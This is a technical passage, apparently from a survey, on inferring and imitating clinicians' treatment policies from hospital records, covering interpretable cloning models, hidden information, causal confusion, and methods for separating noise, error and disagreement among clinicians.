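POETREE (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) produces a decision tree that changes with the patient's history. During training, each fork sends a patient left or right with some probability, based on a weighted sum of the inputs. The algorithm splits an end point only if this improves predictions on held-out data. After training, POETREE keeps only the largest weight at each fork, so that a clinician sees a simple threshold. Each end point gives the probabilities of the actions, a prediction of the next observations, and a numerical summary of the history that feeds into the tree at the next visit.

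In a simulation of 1,000 patients, the doctor treated anyone who had tested positive in the last three steps. POETREE recovered this rule almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99%, compared with 84% for INTERPOLE. Five British clinicians scored each model out of ten for how well they could understand it. POETREE got 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3, and a recurrent neural network 0.3. A plain decision tree that ignored history got 9.3 but predicted little better than chance.

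Pace and colleagues also flag visits where the tree predicted a scan with 90% probability and the doctor didn't order one. These visits made up 8.4% of the Alzheimer's data. Some of the doctors' decisions could be mistakes, but a perfectly calibrated model's 90% predictions are wrong one time in ten, and a doctor may have had a good reason that isn't in the data.

Contextualized policy recovery (CPR) lets the decision rule vary with the patient's history. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024), a recurrent network reads that history and outputs the coefficients of a logistic regression, which then predicts the action from the current measurements. A clinician can see from the coefficients how much temperature or creatinine counts for this patient today. For patients already on antibiotics, for example, high creatinine, a possible sign of kidney damage,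 makes continuing them less likely. The step from history to coefficients is still a black box. A second version also makes the effect of every past observation readable, but its AUROC on antibiotics is two or three points lower.

These are the models' AUROC percentages on the two tasks:

| Model | What a clinician can see | MRI scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | Beliefs about the diagnosis, and where each action becomes likely | 60 or 44 | 65 |
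| POETREE | A tree that depends on history | 62 | 68 |
| CPR | Weights on current measurements for one patient | 72 | 82 |
| Logistic regression | One set of weights for everyone | 66 | 57 |
| Recurrent neural network | Nothing directly | 72 | 83 |

The last three rows come from Deuschel and colleagues, who took the scores for the other two models from earlier papers. Comparing scores across papers is unreliable. INTERPOLE scored 60% on MRI scans when its creators tested it, but 44%, worse than guessing, when Pace and colleagues did. The recurrent network that Pace and colleagues tested scored 67% on antibiotics, while the one in the table scored 83%. Since scores for the same kind of model can differ by 16 points between papers, much of CPR's 14-point lead over POETREE may come from differences in set-up.

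Much of CPR's success on antibiotics may also come from predicting that treatment will continue. Its coefficients form separate clusters that depend almost entirely on whether the patient had antibiotics the day before.

In more recent work, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues use models that people can't interpret, then fit small decision trees to show where those models disagree with clinicians. For TabPFN's predictions about the oxygen supply, disagreement was concentrated where oxygen was at moderate levels and had changed little. Matsson and colleagues instead keep the model readable in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They use one tree to predict whether treatment will change, another to predict the new treatment, and a third to predict the patient's first treatment. In rheumatoid arthritis, this combination had an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 92.0%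 for a single tree and 91.8% for a recurrent network, and half the single tree's calibration error. In sepsis, where staff adjust doses continually, splitting up the decision did not improve performance.

### Following the most common action

These trees are mainly meant to produce a new policy. Each branch ends in a group of patients whom clinicians treat similarly, and the policy gives everyone in the group the most common treatment. Matsson and colleagues describe this as standardizing practice around the collective judgement of many clinicians. A looser version assigns the two or three most common treatments in proportion to how often clinicians choose them.

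The researchers tested the idea on 1,565 arthritis patients and on the first 24 hours of care for 11,482 sepsis patients. The arthritis reward was 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit. The sepsis reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They repeated the analysis over 50 random splits of the data, and estimated each policy's results by giving more weight to test patients whose recorded treatment fitted that policy. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients behind each estimate. Ranges in the table cover the middle half of the results from the 50 splits.

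| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Effective sample | Sepsis: estimated value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common action | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

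Random treatment has the highest estimate for sepsis, but that estimate means little because it rests on one or two patients. The estimates for the most common action rest on far more patients, because many actually received that treatment. In arthritis, its estimated advantage is 1.8 points of disease activity. In sepsis, the figures correspond to survival of about 87% instead of 86%, and the ranges overlap, so there is no clear evidence of a benefit.

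The arthritis result may have another explanation. The most common action is usually to continue the current drug, and patients who continue tend to be those the drug is helping. The weighting corrects for this only as far as the trees capture why doctors switch drugs. If doctors switch patients who are doing badly in ways the trees miss, continuing will look better than it is.

There is still a good argument for following the most common action in each state. If, in the two-state example, the treatments at normal pressure and the failures to treat at low pressure are independent slips, this policy removes them all. Treatment then falls from 19% of steps to 11%, and patients spend slightly less time with low pressure.

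Now suppose that most of the clinicians wrongly believe in treating at normal pressure, and do so 60% of the time. Treating is then the most common action for every patient, so the policy always treats. Useless treatments rise from 53% of steps to 89%. With two actions to choose from, the policy eliminates any error made in fewer than half of decisions and always repeats any error made in more than half.

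With more than two actions, the most common one may not reflect what most clinicians think. If 40% of clinicians give no vasopressor and the other 60% divide equally among four dose levels, "none" is the most common choice, although most would treat. Merging the four levels into one would make treatment the most common choice.

In the arthritis data, estimated disease activity mostly fell when the researchers raised the probability of switching drugs above the clinicians' own. The estimates also became much less certain, but if they are right, most doctors in the registry wait too long to change treatment, and a policy based on the most common action would wait even longer.

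Cloning can't detect mistakes in the decisions it copies, because its objective has no term for whether patients benefit. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol alone. A model cloned from these doctors would do the same, even if many other factors should count. Imitation is only as good as the evidence behind the behaviour, and it fails where the whole profession doesn't know how to treat a disease.

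Matsson and colleagues try to use that evidence in a version that compares the two or three most common treatments in each group and picks the one with the best average outcome. Its estimated values are higher in both diseases, but each estimate rests on fewer than 20 patients. The averages can also mislead. If doctors save a strong drug for patients who look sicker than their recorded data indicate, the drug will have worse average outcomes than the alternatives even if it is the best choice for those patients.

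## When the clinician knew more than the record shows

Suppose treatment B is best for most patients, but treatment A is better for the quarter who have low blood pressure. Doctors check blood pressure and choose correctly every time, but the dataset doesn't record it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show how missing data can make good decisions look bad. A standard method for inferring goals would give B the higher reward and count every choice of A, a quarter of all decisions, as a mistake.

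A different group of doctors, who believe B is best for everyone but give A by accident a quarter of the time, could produce the same data. Either way, the record shows A for 25% of patients and B for 75%, and no recorded variable predicts who gets which. Data on more patients wouldn't distinguish the two groups, because the proportions would stay the same. Under the softmax choice rule, both records imply that the doctors value B over A by 1.1σ for every patient. That is a fair description of the careless doctors but wrong about the careful ones, who strongly prefer A for some patients and B for the rest. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more.

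If the same patient gets A at every visit, the choice is probably not an accident. The doctor may know something that isn't in the record, or may just have a fixed preference for A.

Outcomes can also help show whether doctors used information missing from the record. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested whether emergency doctors used anything beyond the nine inputs of a common risk score when deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients with nearly identical inputs, then repeatedly swapped the decisions within pairs at random. If the doctors had no extra information, the swapped decisions should match who turned out to need hospital care about as well as the real ones did. The real decisions matched better, which is strong evidence that the doctors used something outside the score. Yet the score was arguably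 more accurate than the doctors, so doctors can know more than the record shows and still make mistakes.

This test is harder to apply to treatments, because a treatment changes the outcome that the researcher would use to judge it.

For the same reason, missing information can distort the apparent effect of a treatment. In the two-state example, treatment looks useless at normal pressure because 90% of patients stay normal with or without it. Suppose that figure comes from the record, and clinicians treat only the one patient in ten they can see is bleeding. Without treatment, half of these bleeding patients would have low pressure at the next step. Treatment therefore raises their chance of staying normal from 50% to 90%, but the record has no untreated bleeding patients to compare them with. A researcher would conclude that clinicians treat people who don't need it.

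### Causal confusion

A record can also mislead by containing too much. Causal confusion happens when a model relies on a sign that a decision was made instead of the reason for it. In intensive care, for example, staff often insert an arterial line, which measures blood pressure continuously, when they start a vasopressor. A model that has the line as an input can predict who gets a vasopressor well without information about why the patient needed it. A reward inferred from that model might wrongly suggest that clinicians value treating patients because they have arterial lines.

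The name comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded braking very well, but it fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the car has started braking. A model trained on images without the dashboard has to use a pedestrian in front of the car as its cue to brake, and it drives better.

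They tested this by adding the previous action to the state in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this improved predictions of held-out expert decisions but lowered scores when the model played. They also cite a driving simulation in which a model given the car's past positions predicted held-out decisions better than a model without them. When the two models drove, the one given past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The previous action is the most common misleading sign in medical data too, as the arthritis results showed.

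To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the inputs. They then looked for the right subset by asking the expert about states where policies using different subsets chose different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Researchers who have only hospital records can do neither. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the previous-action version the copycat problem and offers a remedy that needs only recorded data.

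Older models repeated past actions more than the human demonstrators did. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion policies, a newer kind of robot controller, had the opposite fault of making too little use of past actions.

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the underlying problem is that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. One of their simulated robots had to enter a seven-digit password. They gave it extra training in tracking how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information it needed. Its tracking improved on held-out demonstrations, but its success rate at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

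Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that researchers still disagree about whether the cause is confusion or just unfamiliar states. Either way, they call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because each case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

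Researchers can remove variables that the decision itself could have produced, if they know which ones those are. Past actions are harder to handle because they can also contain information about the patient. A clinician who started a vasopressor an hour ago, when blood pressure was normal, had probably seen something worrying, but the same entry isn't evidence of that if a policy trained to imitate clinicians started the drug.

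*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what happens when a copy ignores this difference. One of five options is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, but the copy has to work it out from unreliable feedback. In some versions, a copy trained only on records picks an option at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and keeps repeating it, so it is right one time in five even after 2,000 steps. Copies that learn by interacting with the environment match the expert whenever the feedback contains any information.

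When the aim is only to describe clinicians or infer their goals, their past actions are legitimate evidence of what they knew. But these actions can't reveal everything. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert can see, which past actions may help to infer, from those that even the expert can't see, which create misleading correlations in the record.

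### When copying still works

Some missing information is harmless. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when, using causal diagrams in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. A medical version might look like this:

```
recorded state ────────┐
      │                │
      ▼                ▼
  treatment ──────► outcome
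      ▲                ▲
      │                │
unrecorded sign ───────┘
```

The unrecorded sign could be how pale the patient looks. The aim is to learn a policy from the record that would lead to the same outcomes as the clinicians' decisions in every situation that fits the diagram. We can check whether such a policy exists by deleting the arrow from treatment to outcome and looking for other connections between them. One runs through the recorded state, but the policy can block it by taking that state as an input. Another runs through the unrecorded sign, and nothing in the record can block it, so no policy learned from the record is guaranteed to do as well as the clinicians.

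Behaviour cloning works if the sign affects the clinician's choice but not the outcome, so there is no arrow from the sign to the outcome. For example, a clinician may choose whichever of two equally good drugs is on the nearest shelf. Cloning also works if the record contains the same information in another form. A clinician may respond to an alarm that isn't in the record, but a model can use the recorded heart rate that set it off.

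More exactly, there must be a set Z of recorded variables, available before the decision, such that treatment and outcome are independent given Z once the arrows out of treatment are removed from the diagram. The copy then chooses each treatment with probability P(treatment | Z). Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that, for a single decision, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee based on the diagram alone.

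The blood-pressure example does not meet the condition. A policy that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would give A to a random quarter of patients. It would choose the wrong treatment for 37.5% of all patients, although the doctors it copies are never wrong. Giving everyone B would be wrong for only 25%.

Using more of the recorded variables can make a copy of an expert perform worse. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a robot in a maze with a hidden wind. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the policy trained to copy the expert has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but when the wind changes, a policy that relies on it runs into walls. In a medium-sized maze, the expert succeeded 88% of the time and behaviour cloning without the compass succeeded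 78% of the time, while behaviour cloning with all the recorded variables never succeeded.

Including the compass made little difference for three other algorithms as long as the wind behaved as it had in training. This is another reason to test on data from other hospitals and later years.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to sequences of decisions. The method checks the decisions from last to first, assuming the copy makes all the later ones. A decision passes if recorded variables block the other connections, as before, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the copy has made the later decisions.

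For example, a doctor may choose a first antibiotic because of something the patient said, and a laboratory may identify the bacteria the next day. A decision rule copied from the record can't reproduce the first choice, but it can base the second on the laboratory result. This is enough only if the second drug makes up for any harm from the first, which it may not do if the infection moves fast.

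Researchers have to draw the diagram themselves, and they can't tell from the treatment record whether an unrecorded sign affects outcomes. In a hospital they are safer assuming that it does, because clinicians examine patients for signs that matter to their recovery. The condition then usually fails, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how much the missing information matters.

### Measuring how much may be missing

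Benac and colleagues do without a diagram. They assume that clinicians are near-optimal and look for the smallest change that would make their decisions appear so. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, starts from a reward that all hospital stays share and gives each stay n its own adjustment:

rₙ(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a), summed over the reference points k

Here x is the recorded state, r̄ is the shared reward, and each μₖ is a point among the recorded states. The weight κ is 1 when x is at μₖ and shrinks towards 0 as x moves away from it, and zₙ(k, a) is the extra reward for action a near that point during stay n. The size of a stay's perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its z's, and the final measure is the average of these sizes over all stays.

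The z's have to enter the reward in this restricted way. If the model could multiply them by any number, it could make them arbitrarily small and compensate with a larger multiplier, so their size would be meaningless.

The method has two phases:

1. With every z set to zero, it fits the shared reward using maximum-entropy IRL, so that the recorded state explains as much of the behaviour as it can.
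2. It freezes the shared reward and fits the z's to what remains unexplained, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the policy at z = 0 close to the one from the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the z's.

In both phases, another penalty keeps the values consistent with the rewards and the recorded next states, which stops the model from simply cloning the actions.

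In the blood-pressure example, the first phase would put B ahead by 1.1σ for everyone. Suppose the second phase has to make each patient's actual treatment 90% likely, which takes a lead of 2.2σ. Patients who got B then need another 1.1σ in favour of B, and patients who got A need 3.3σ in favour of A. The average across all patients is about 1.6σ. The careless doctors' record would give the same result.

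Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. "Match" is the percentage of recorded actions that the model gets right. For navigation, it counts only actions taken where routes split.

| Task | What the model can see | Match, phase 1 | Match, phase 2 | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
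| Navigation, two independent choices | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer | All but one weak predictor | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer | Two tissue measurements and time | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Low blood pressure in intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Low blood pressure in intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
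| Low blood pressure in intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, a simulated traveller turned left or right depending on variables that the researchers knew but the model couldn't see. One hidden variable produced about the same perturbation whether it controlled one turn or two, and two independent hidden variables produced more than twice as much. The z's were concentrated where the routes split.

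The cancer simulator covers 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The perturbation was three times as large with the least complete version of the data as with the most complete. It was largest around the months when the first phase predicted treatment poorly.

The real data covered 1,684 MIMIC-IV stays and included 14 clinical variables and the time step. The model's options each hour were no treatment, a vasopressor, fluids, or both. Adding weak predictors to the time step barely changed the perturbation, while adding all the recorded features cut it from 13.7 to 5.6. The perturbation therefore seems to depend on how relevant the recorded information is, not just on the number of variables.

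The rise in matching from 63% to 89% is less informative. Each stay averages about 60 decisions, and its adjustment has 120 numbers, although the penalty pushes many of them close to zero. The method fits these numbers to the same decisions used to measure matching, so the 89% shows how well it fits past stays and gives little information about new patients. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that z could reach a perfect match by encoding a stay's whole sequence of actions.

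The bigger limitation is the assumption that clinicians are near-optimal. If they make mistakes, the z's will absorb those as well, and the mistakes will look like missing information. The simulated experts were all near-optimal, so the tests show that the measure tracks hidden information when the assumption holds, but not that it can distinguish hidden information from error. Adding random mistakes to the simulated experts' decisions would show how much the perturbation grows when no more information is missing.

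The measure also shows how much may be missing from the record, but it doesn't identify what is missing. An adjustment towards vasopressors at borderline blood pressure could reflect bleeding, a colleague's advice, or one doctor's habits. With many clinical variables, the reference points become harder to place and need much more data.

### What to do when the measure is large

The size of the perturbation depends on the noise scale, which Benac and colleagues kept fixed, and on the reference points, so 5.6 in intensive care isn't comparable with 0.54 in the cancer simulator. One way to judge its size is to hide variables known to matter and see how much the perturbation rises. In the intensive-care data, the perturbation with all recorded features is still 41% of the perturbation with time alone, which is a good reason to suspect that something important is missing or that clinicians often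 err.

Benac and colleagues recommend better data collection, more caution in later analyses, and methods designed to handle missing observations. The z's can guide data collection because they show which situations need the largest adjustments. Researchers can ask clinicians what they look for in those situations, or have them note their reasons as they decide. Researchers can then add the suggested variables and run the method again. If the perturbation falls sharply, at least part of the apparent error probably came from missing information.

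If it stays large, researchers can still use the behaviour policy to describe what clinicians do. But they shouldn't count departures from the inferred reward as mistakes, or train a system to maximize that reward, until they have other evidence about what the clinicians knew.

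## Telling noise, error and disagreement apart

In the two-state example, clinicians treat low blood pressure 80% of the time. Under the softmax choice rule, this means that they value treating over waiting by 1.4σ and that the other 20% is noise. But at least five different situations could produce the same figure:

| Explanation | How it could produce 80% | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Every clinician means to treat everyone but fails to one time in five | The same clinician treats similar patients differently |
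| Stable differences | Four clinicians in five always treat, and one never does | Each clinician is consistent, but they differ from each other |
| Changing goals | Everyone treats for the first four days of a stay and stops on the fifth | Choices for similar patients depend on the stage of the case |
| Diagnostic skill | 80% of patients need treatment. Skilled clinicians treat those patients, and unskilled ones treat a random 80% | Clinicians with similar patients get different results |
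| Systematic misjudgement | Everyone wrongly believes the drug is useless in older patients, who are a fifth of the total | Patients who would predictably benefit go untreated |

A reminder to treat would help with slips, but not with clinicians who don't believe in the drug. The error in an inferred reward would also depend on the cause. If clinicians have stable differences, the reward would show a mild 1.4σ preference that none of them has, because four in five strongly favour treating and one in five strongly favours waiting. If they systematically misjudge the drug, the reward would suggest that they care less about older patients, when they only have a false belief about the drug.

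### Linking decisions to clinicians

Repeated decisions by the same person can separate slips from stable differences between people. Suppose one clinician sees two similar patients. If every clinician treats 80% of the time, there is a 64% chance that both patients get treatment and a 4% chance that neither does, so the two decisions agree 68% of the time. If four clinicians in five always treat and one never does, the two decisions always agree. Decisions by two different clinicians agree 68% of the time in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases using records without clinician identifiers, however many patients they cover.

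The patients have to be similar in fact as well as in the record. A clinician who works in only one unit may look consistent because the patients there are alike, and one who responds to unrecorded signs may look erratic. Comparing clinicians who share a rota helps with differences in patients between units, but not with unrecorded signs.

In intensive care, it can also be hard to tell who made a decision. The staff code recorded for an infusion may belong to the nurse who entered it, while the plan came from several doctors on a ward round.

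### Sorting decisions into groups

When researchers suspect that people follow several decision rules but don't know who follows which, they can fit a mixture model. The usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts with a guess at the groups and repeatedly refines it.

Suppose the current guess is that 80% of clinicians are in a group that treats 95% of the time, and 20% are in a group that treats 20% of the time. The average treatment rate is still 80%. One clinician has treated three of five similar patients. The expectation step calculates how likely that record is under each group's rule and weights the result by the group's share of clinicians, which gives a 63% chance that this clinician belongs to the first group. If the clinician had treated only two of the five, the chance would be 2%. The maximization step then refits each group's rule, counting 63% of this clinician's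 decisions towards the first group and 37% towards the second, and updates the shares. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

This only works with several decisions per clinician. With one each, any two groups that average 80% fit equally well.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation from North Carolina State University, uses a version called EM-EDM. It learns each group's policy with energy-based distribution matching (EDM), the variant of cloning that also models how often states occur. Islam stopped adding groups when some were empty or the fit stopped improving much.

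EM-EDM groups patients' stays, and its input doesn't identify clinicians. The stays in a group could therefore have a kind of clinician in common, or just a kind of patient. The method also assumes that each stay follows one policy throughout, even though several shifts of staff may have been involved.

Researchers also have no correct answer to check the groups against. *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data* (Ejilemele, 2025) proposes a method for cases where the number of experts is unknown. In tests on simulated patients and MIMIC, the method predicted actions and recovered behaviours better than the alternatives. But nobody knows the experts' real policies in MIMIC, so the evidence that the groups there are clinically meaningful comes from inspecting plots.

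### Estimating each person's expertise

If the record does identify the decision-makers, a model can give each of them their own parameters. IRLEED, from Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assumes that there is one true reward r, and that person i acts on a distorted version of it, r + εᵢ. Each person also has a precision βᵢ, the inverse of the noise scale σ:

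πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)), with Qᵢ calculated from r + εᵢ

A large εᵢ means the person is pursuing something different from the true reward, and a small βᵢ means they often slip. The algorithm alternates between these steps:

1. It works out each person's policy from the current guesses.
2. It compares that policy's average behaviour with what the person did, such as how often each reaches a given state.
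3. It changes εᵢ to close that person's gap, and changes r to close everyone's gaps together, with more weight on precise people.
4. It lowers βᵢ if the modelled policy would earn more than the person did under their own distorted reward, and raises it if the policy would earn less.

Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five imperfect demonstrators at a time in a small grid world, using 121 combinations of bias and noise. IRLEED's policies did 30% better on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all demonstrators as one expert. In a simulated Moon-landing task with three noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED's policy, learned only from their records, scored 34% more than the best demonstrator. A comparable method without individual parameters scored 19% less than the best demonstrator. The two methods did about equally well when all the demonstrators were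 good. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not test IRLEED in a clinical setting.

These simulations suit IRLEED because the errors are random and independent, so they tend to cancel out across people. But clinicians train at the same schools and read the same guidelines, so they can share errors. If they all undervalue a treatment, the model includes the shared error in r and none of them appears biased. If only one of five clinicians has noticed that the treatment works, the model assigns that clinician the large εᵢ. The model assumes that the truth lies near the consensus, so its measure of expertise partly reflects agreement with colleagues.

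Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the parameters aren't unique. Adding something to r and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the policies unchanged, and so does halving βᵢ while doubling that person's reward. A clinician who treats 95% of the time may have strong preferences and choose fairly carelessly, or have moderate preferences and choose very carefully. The practical version limits this freedom by penalizing large deviations from the shared reward. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that people's rewards are close to the shared one, which the record can't confirm.

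### Goals that shift within a case

A clinician may try to cure a patient on Monday and, once that looks hopeless, try to keep the patient comfortable on Friday. THEMES, introduced by Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, looks for such shifts. It works in a loop:

1. It divides each stay into stages, so that the patient's measurements follow a similar pattern within a stage. A penalty discourages frequent changes of stage, and the penalty is smaller after a long gap between measurements.
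2. It uses EM-EDM to sort the stages into groups with similar treatment decisions, and fits a policy to each group.
3. It infers a reward for following each policy in each kind of stage, and uses changes in that reward to redraw the boundaries.

Yang and colleagues tested THEMES on antibiotic decisions in 195 hospital stays at Christiana Care, an American health system. A single policy for all the decisions had an AUROC of 82%, and sorting whole stays into groups didn't improve on it. Dividing the stays into stages raised the AUROC to 87%, and grouping those stages by treatment raised it further to 90%. The reward feedback in step 3 added only 0.1 points.

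Islam compared the methods on three datasets, using 14 vital signs and laboratory results as the state. Half the stays in each involved septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. There were 8,188 stays from MIMIC-III, 3,726 from Christiana Care and 5,110 from the Mayo Clinic. These are the AUROC percentages for predicting clinicians' decisions:

| Method | MIMIC-III | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic |
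|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| One policy (EDM) | 63.5 | 55.3 | 64.0 |
| Groups of whole stays (EM-EDM) | 77.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Groups of stages (THEMES) | 93.5 | 61.4 | 64.5 |

THEMES was far ahead on MIMIC-III, but on the Mayo data it barely beat a single policy. Cloning did no better than chance at all three sites, although EDM got up to 64% from the same kind of data. The cloning model was probably poor, so beating it is only weak evidence that another method works well.

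Even the large gain on MIMIC-III doesn't show that anyone's goals changed. In the two-state example, clinicians treat much more often at low pressure than at normal pressure, and a single reward can explain both. A method that divided those stays into stages would find two policies and might label them as two goals. It would be better evidence if clinicians made different choices at different stages for patients in the same condition with the same prospects. A fair test would also compare THEMES with one flexible policy that takes the stage as an input.

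### Weighting decisions by quality

The methods so far describe differences between decisions but don't establish which decisions are better. Islam's next two methods add a measure of quality. In HALIDE, each stay gets a quality score z, and its decisions count in training with weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−αz))

With α = 1, a stay one standard deviation above average has a weight of 0.73, and a stay one standard deviation below has a weight of 0.27. The weights affect how the policies are fitted but not which group a stage belongs to. For patients, the quality score comes from a model that predicts septic shock. Islam also used data on 244 students choosing how to work through probability problems with a tutoring program, and measured quality by how much each student learned.

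One of the dissertation's main findings is that adding poor demonstrations without ranking them makes the model worse. These are the AUROC percentages:

| Training data | Tutoring | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, equal weights | 80.3 | 72.5 | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| Good demonstrations, ranked | 81.3 | 74.2 | 61.6 | 84.5 |
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 76.9 | 67.9 | 62.2 | 85.8 |
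| All demonstrations, ranked (HALIDE) | 82.7 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 87.4 |

The finding holds for tutoring, where poor demonstrations lowered the score by 3.4 points when unranked, and ranking more than made up the loss. But the evidence is weak, because scores varied by 8 to 14 points across only four test periods. The clinical results are mixed. Poor demonstrations hurt performance at Christiana Care even with ranking, made no difference at Mayo, and helped slightly on MIMIC-III.

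CCHAL, the last method, weights individual decisions instead of whole stays:

1. It sorts stays into four groups, by whether the patient seemed at risk of shock before treatment and whether shock followed.
2. It spreads each stay's quality score over its decisions, on the assumption that similar actions in similar states are about equally good.
3. For each decision, it finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who did well and the 15 most similar among patients who did badly, all with the same initial risk. The more the treatments differ between the two sets, the more critical it considers the decision.
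4. It multiplies the two measures and fits policies to the stays that went well, with the product as the weight.
5. It fits a reward under which stays that went well score higher than stays that went badly.

CCHAL's AUROC on MIMIC-III was 93.4%, about the same as THEMES's. On the other two datasets it was higher than THEMES's, at 69.3% for Christiana Care and 67.0% for Mayo. Islam describes CCHAL as better than HALIDE too, but the CCHAL results table doesn't include HALIDE. Comparing results across chapters is risky because THEMES scored 61.4% on Christiana Care in one set of experiments and 72.5% in another, a larger difference than most of the differences between methods.

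In one Christiana Care case, CCHAL recommended treatment seven hours before the clinician gave it. Islam presents this as a prompt response to early warning signs, and it may have been. But a policy of treating everyone on arrival would have recommended treatment even sooner, and the record can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped this patient.

CCHAL's reward doesn't come from clinicians' choices alone, because step 5 assumes that avoiding shock is the goal.

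### When a bad outcome follows a good decision

All of these quality measures treat a bad outcome as a sign of bad decisions, which can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and therefore the same predicted risk, but clinicians can see that 50 of them are pale and clammy. Clinicians correctly treat all 50, because treatment cuts their risk of shock from 60% to 40%. They also correctly leave the other 50 untreated, because treatment wouldn't change their 10% risk.

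| | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Pale patients, all treated | 30 | 20 |
| Other patients, none treated | 45 | 5 |

Clinicians treated 40% of the patients who did well and 80% of those who did badly. A model trained to copy clinicians' decisions only from cases with good outcomes would treat too rarely. CCHAL would also rate the treatment decision as highly critical, because clinicians treated the two groups so differently, and would fit a reward that favours waiting. If clinicians waited with every patient, 35 patients would go into shock instead of 25. Matching patients on predicted risk doesn't help, because the record doesn't include the sign that separates them.

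Luck causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues chose their 195 expert demonstrations by training 100 models to predict shock from data recorded before the first treatment, then keeping the patients who were predicted to go into shock but didn't. If 1,000 patients each have an 80% risk of shock regardless of treatment, about 200 will avoid it, and this method would count all 200 as examples of expert care.

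In Islam's data, a patient with the right diagnosis code counts as having had shock if they had persistent low blood pressure or received any vasopressor. If a clinician gives a vasopressor early enough to prevent a long period of low pressure, the patient could therefore be counted as having had shock even though the treatment worked.

### Using chance to compare clinicians

Economists also judge decisions by outcomes, but they look for settings where patients are assigned to doctors almost at random. If two doctors have similar patients on average, differences in severity can't explain a lasting difference in their results.

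This makes it possible to separate skill from preference. Suppose three radiologists each read 100 chest X-rays, and 10 patients in each set have pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 4 |

B may be as skilled as A but more worried about missing a case. Caution alone can't explain C's results. A radiologist who becomes more cautious without losing skill still diagnoses everyone they would have diagnosed before, plus some others, so they can't miss more cases. C diagnoses more patients than A and still misses more cases, so C must be worse at reading X-rays. B and C have the same diagnosis rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

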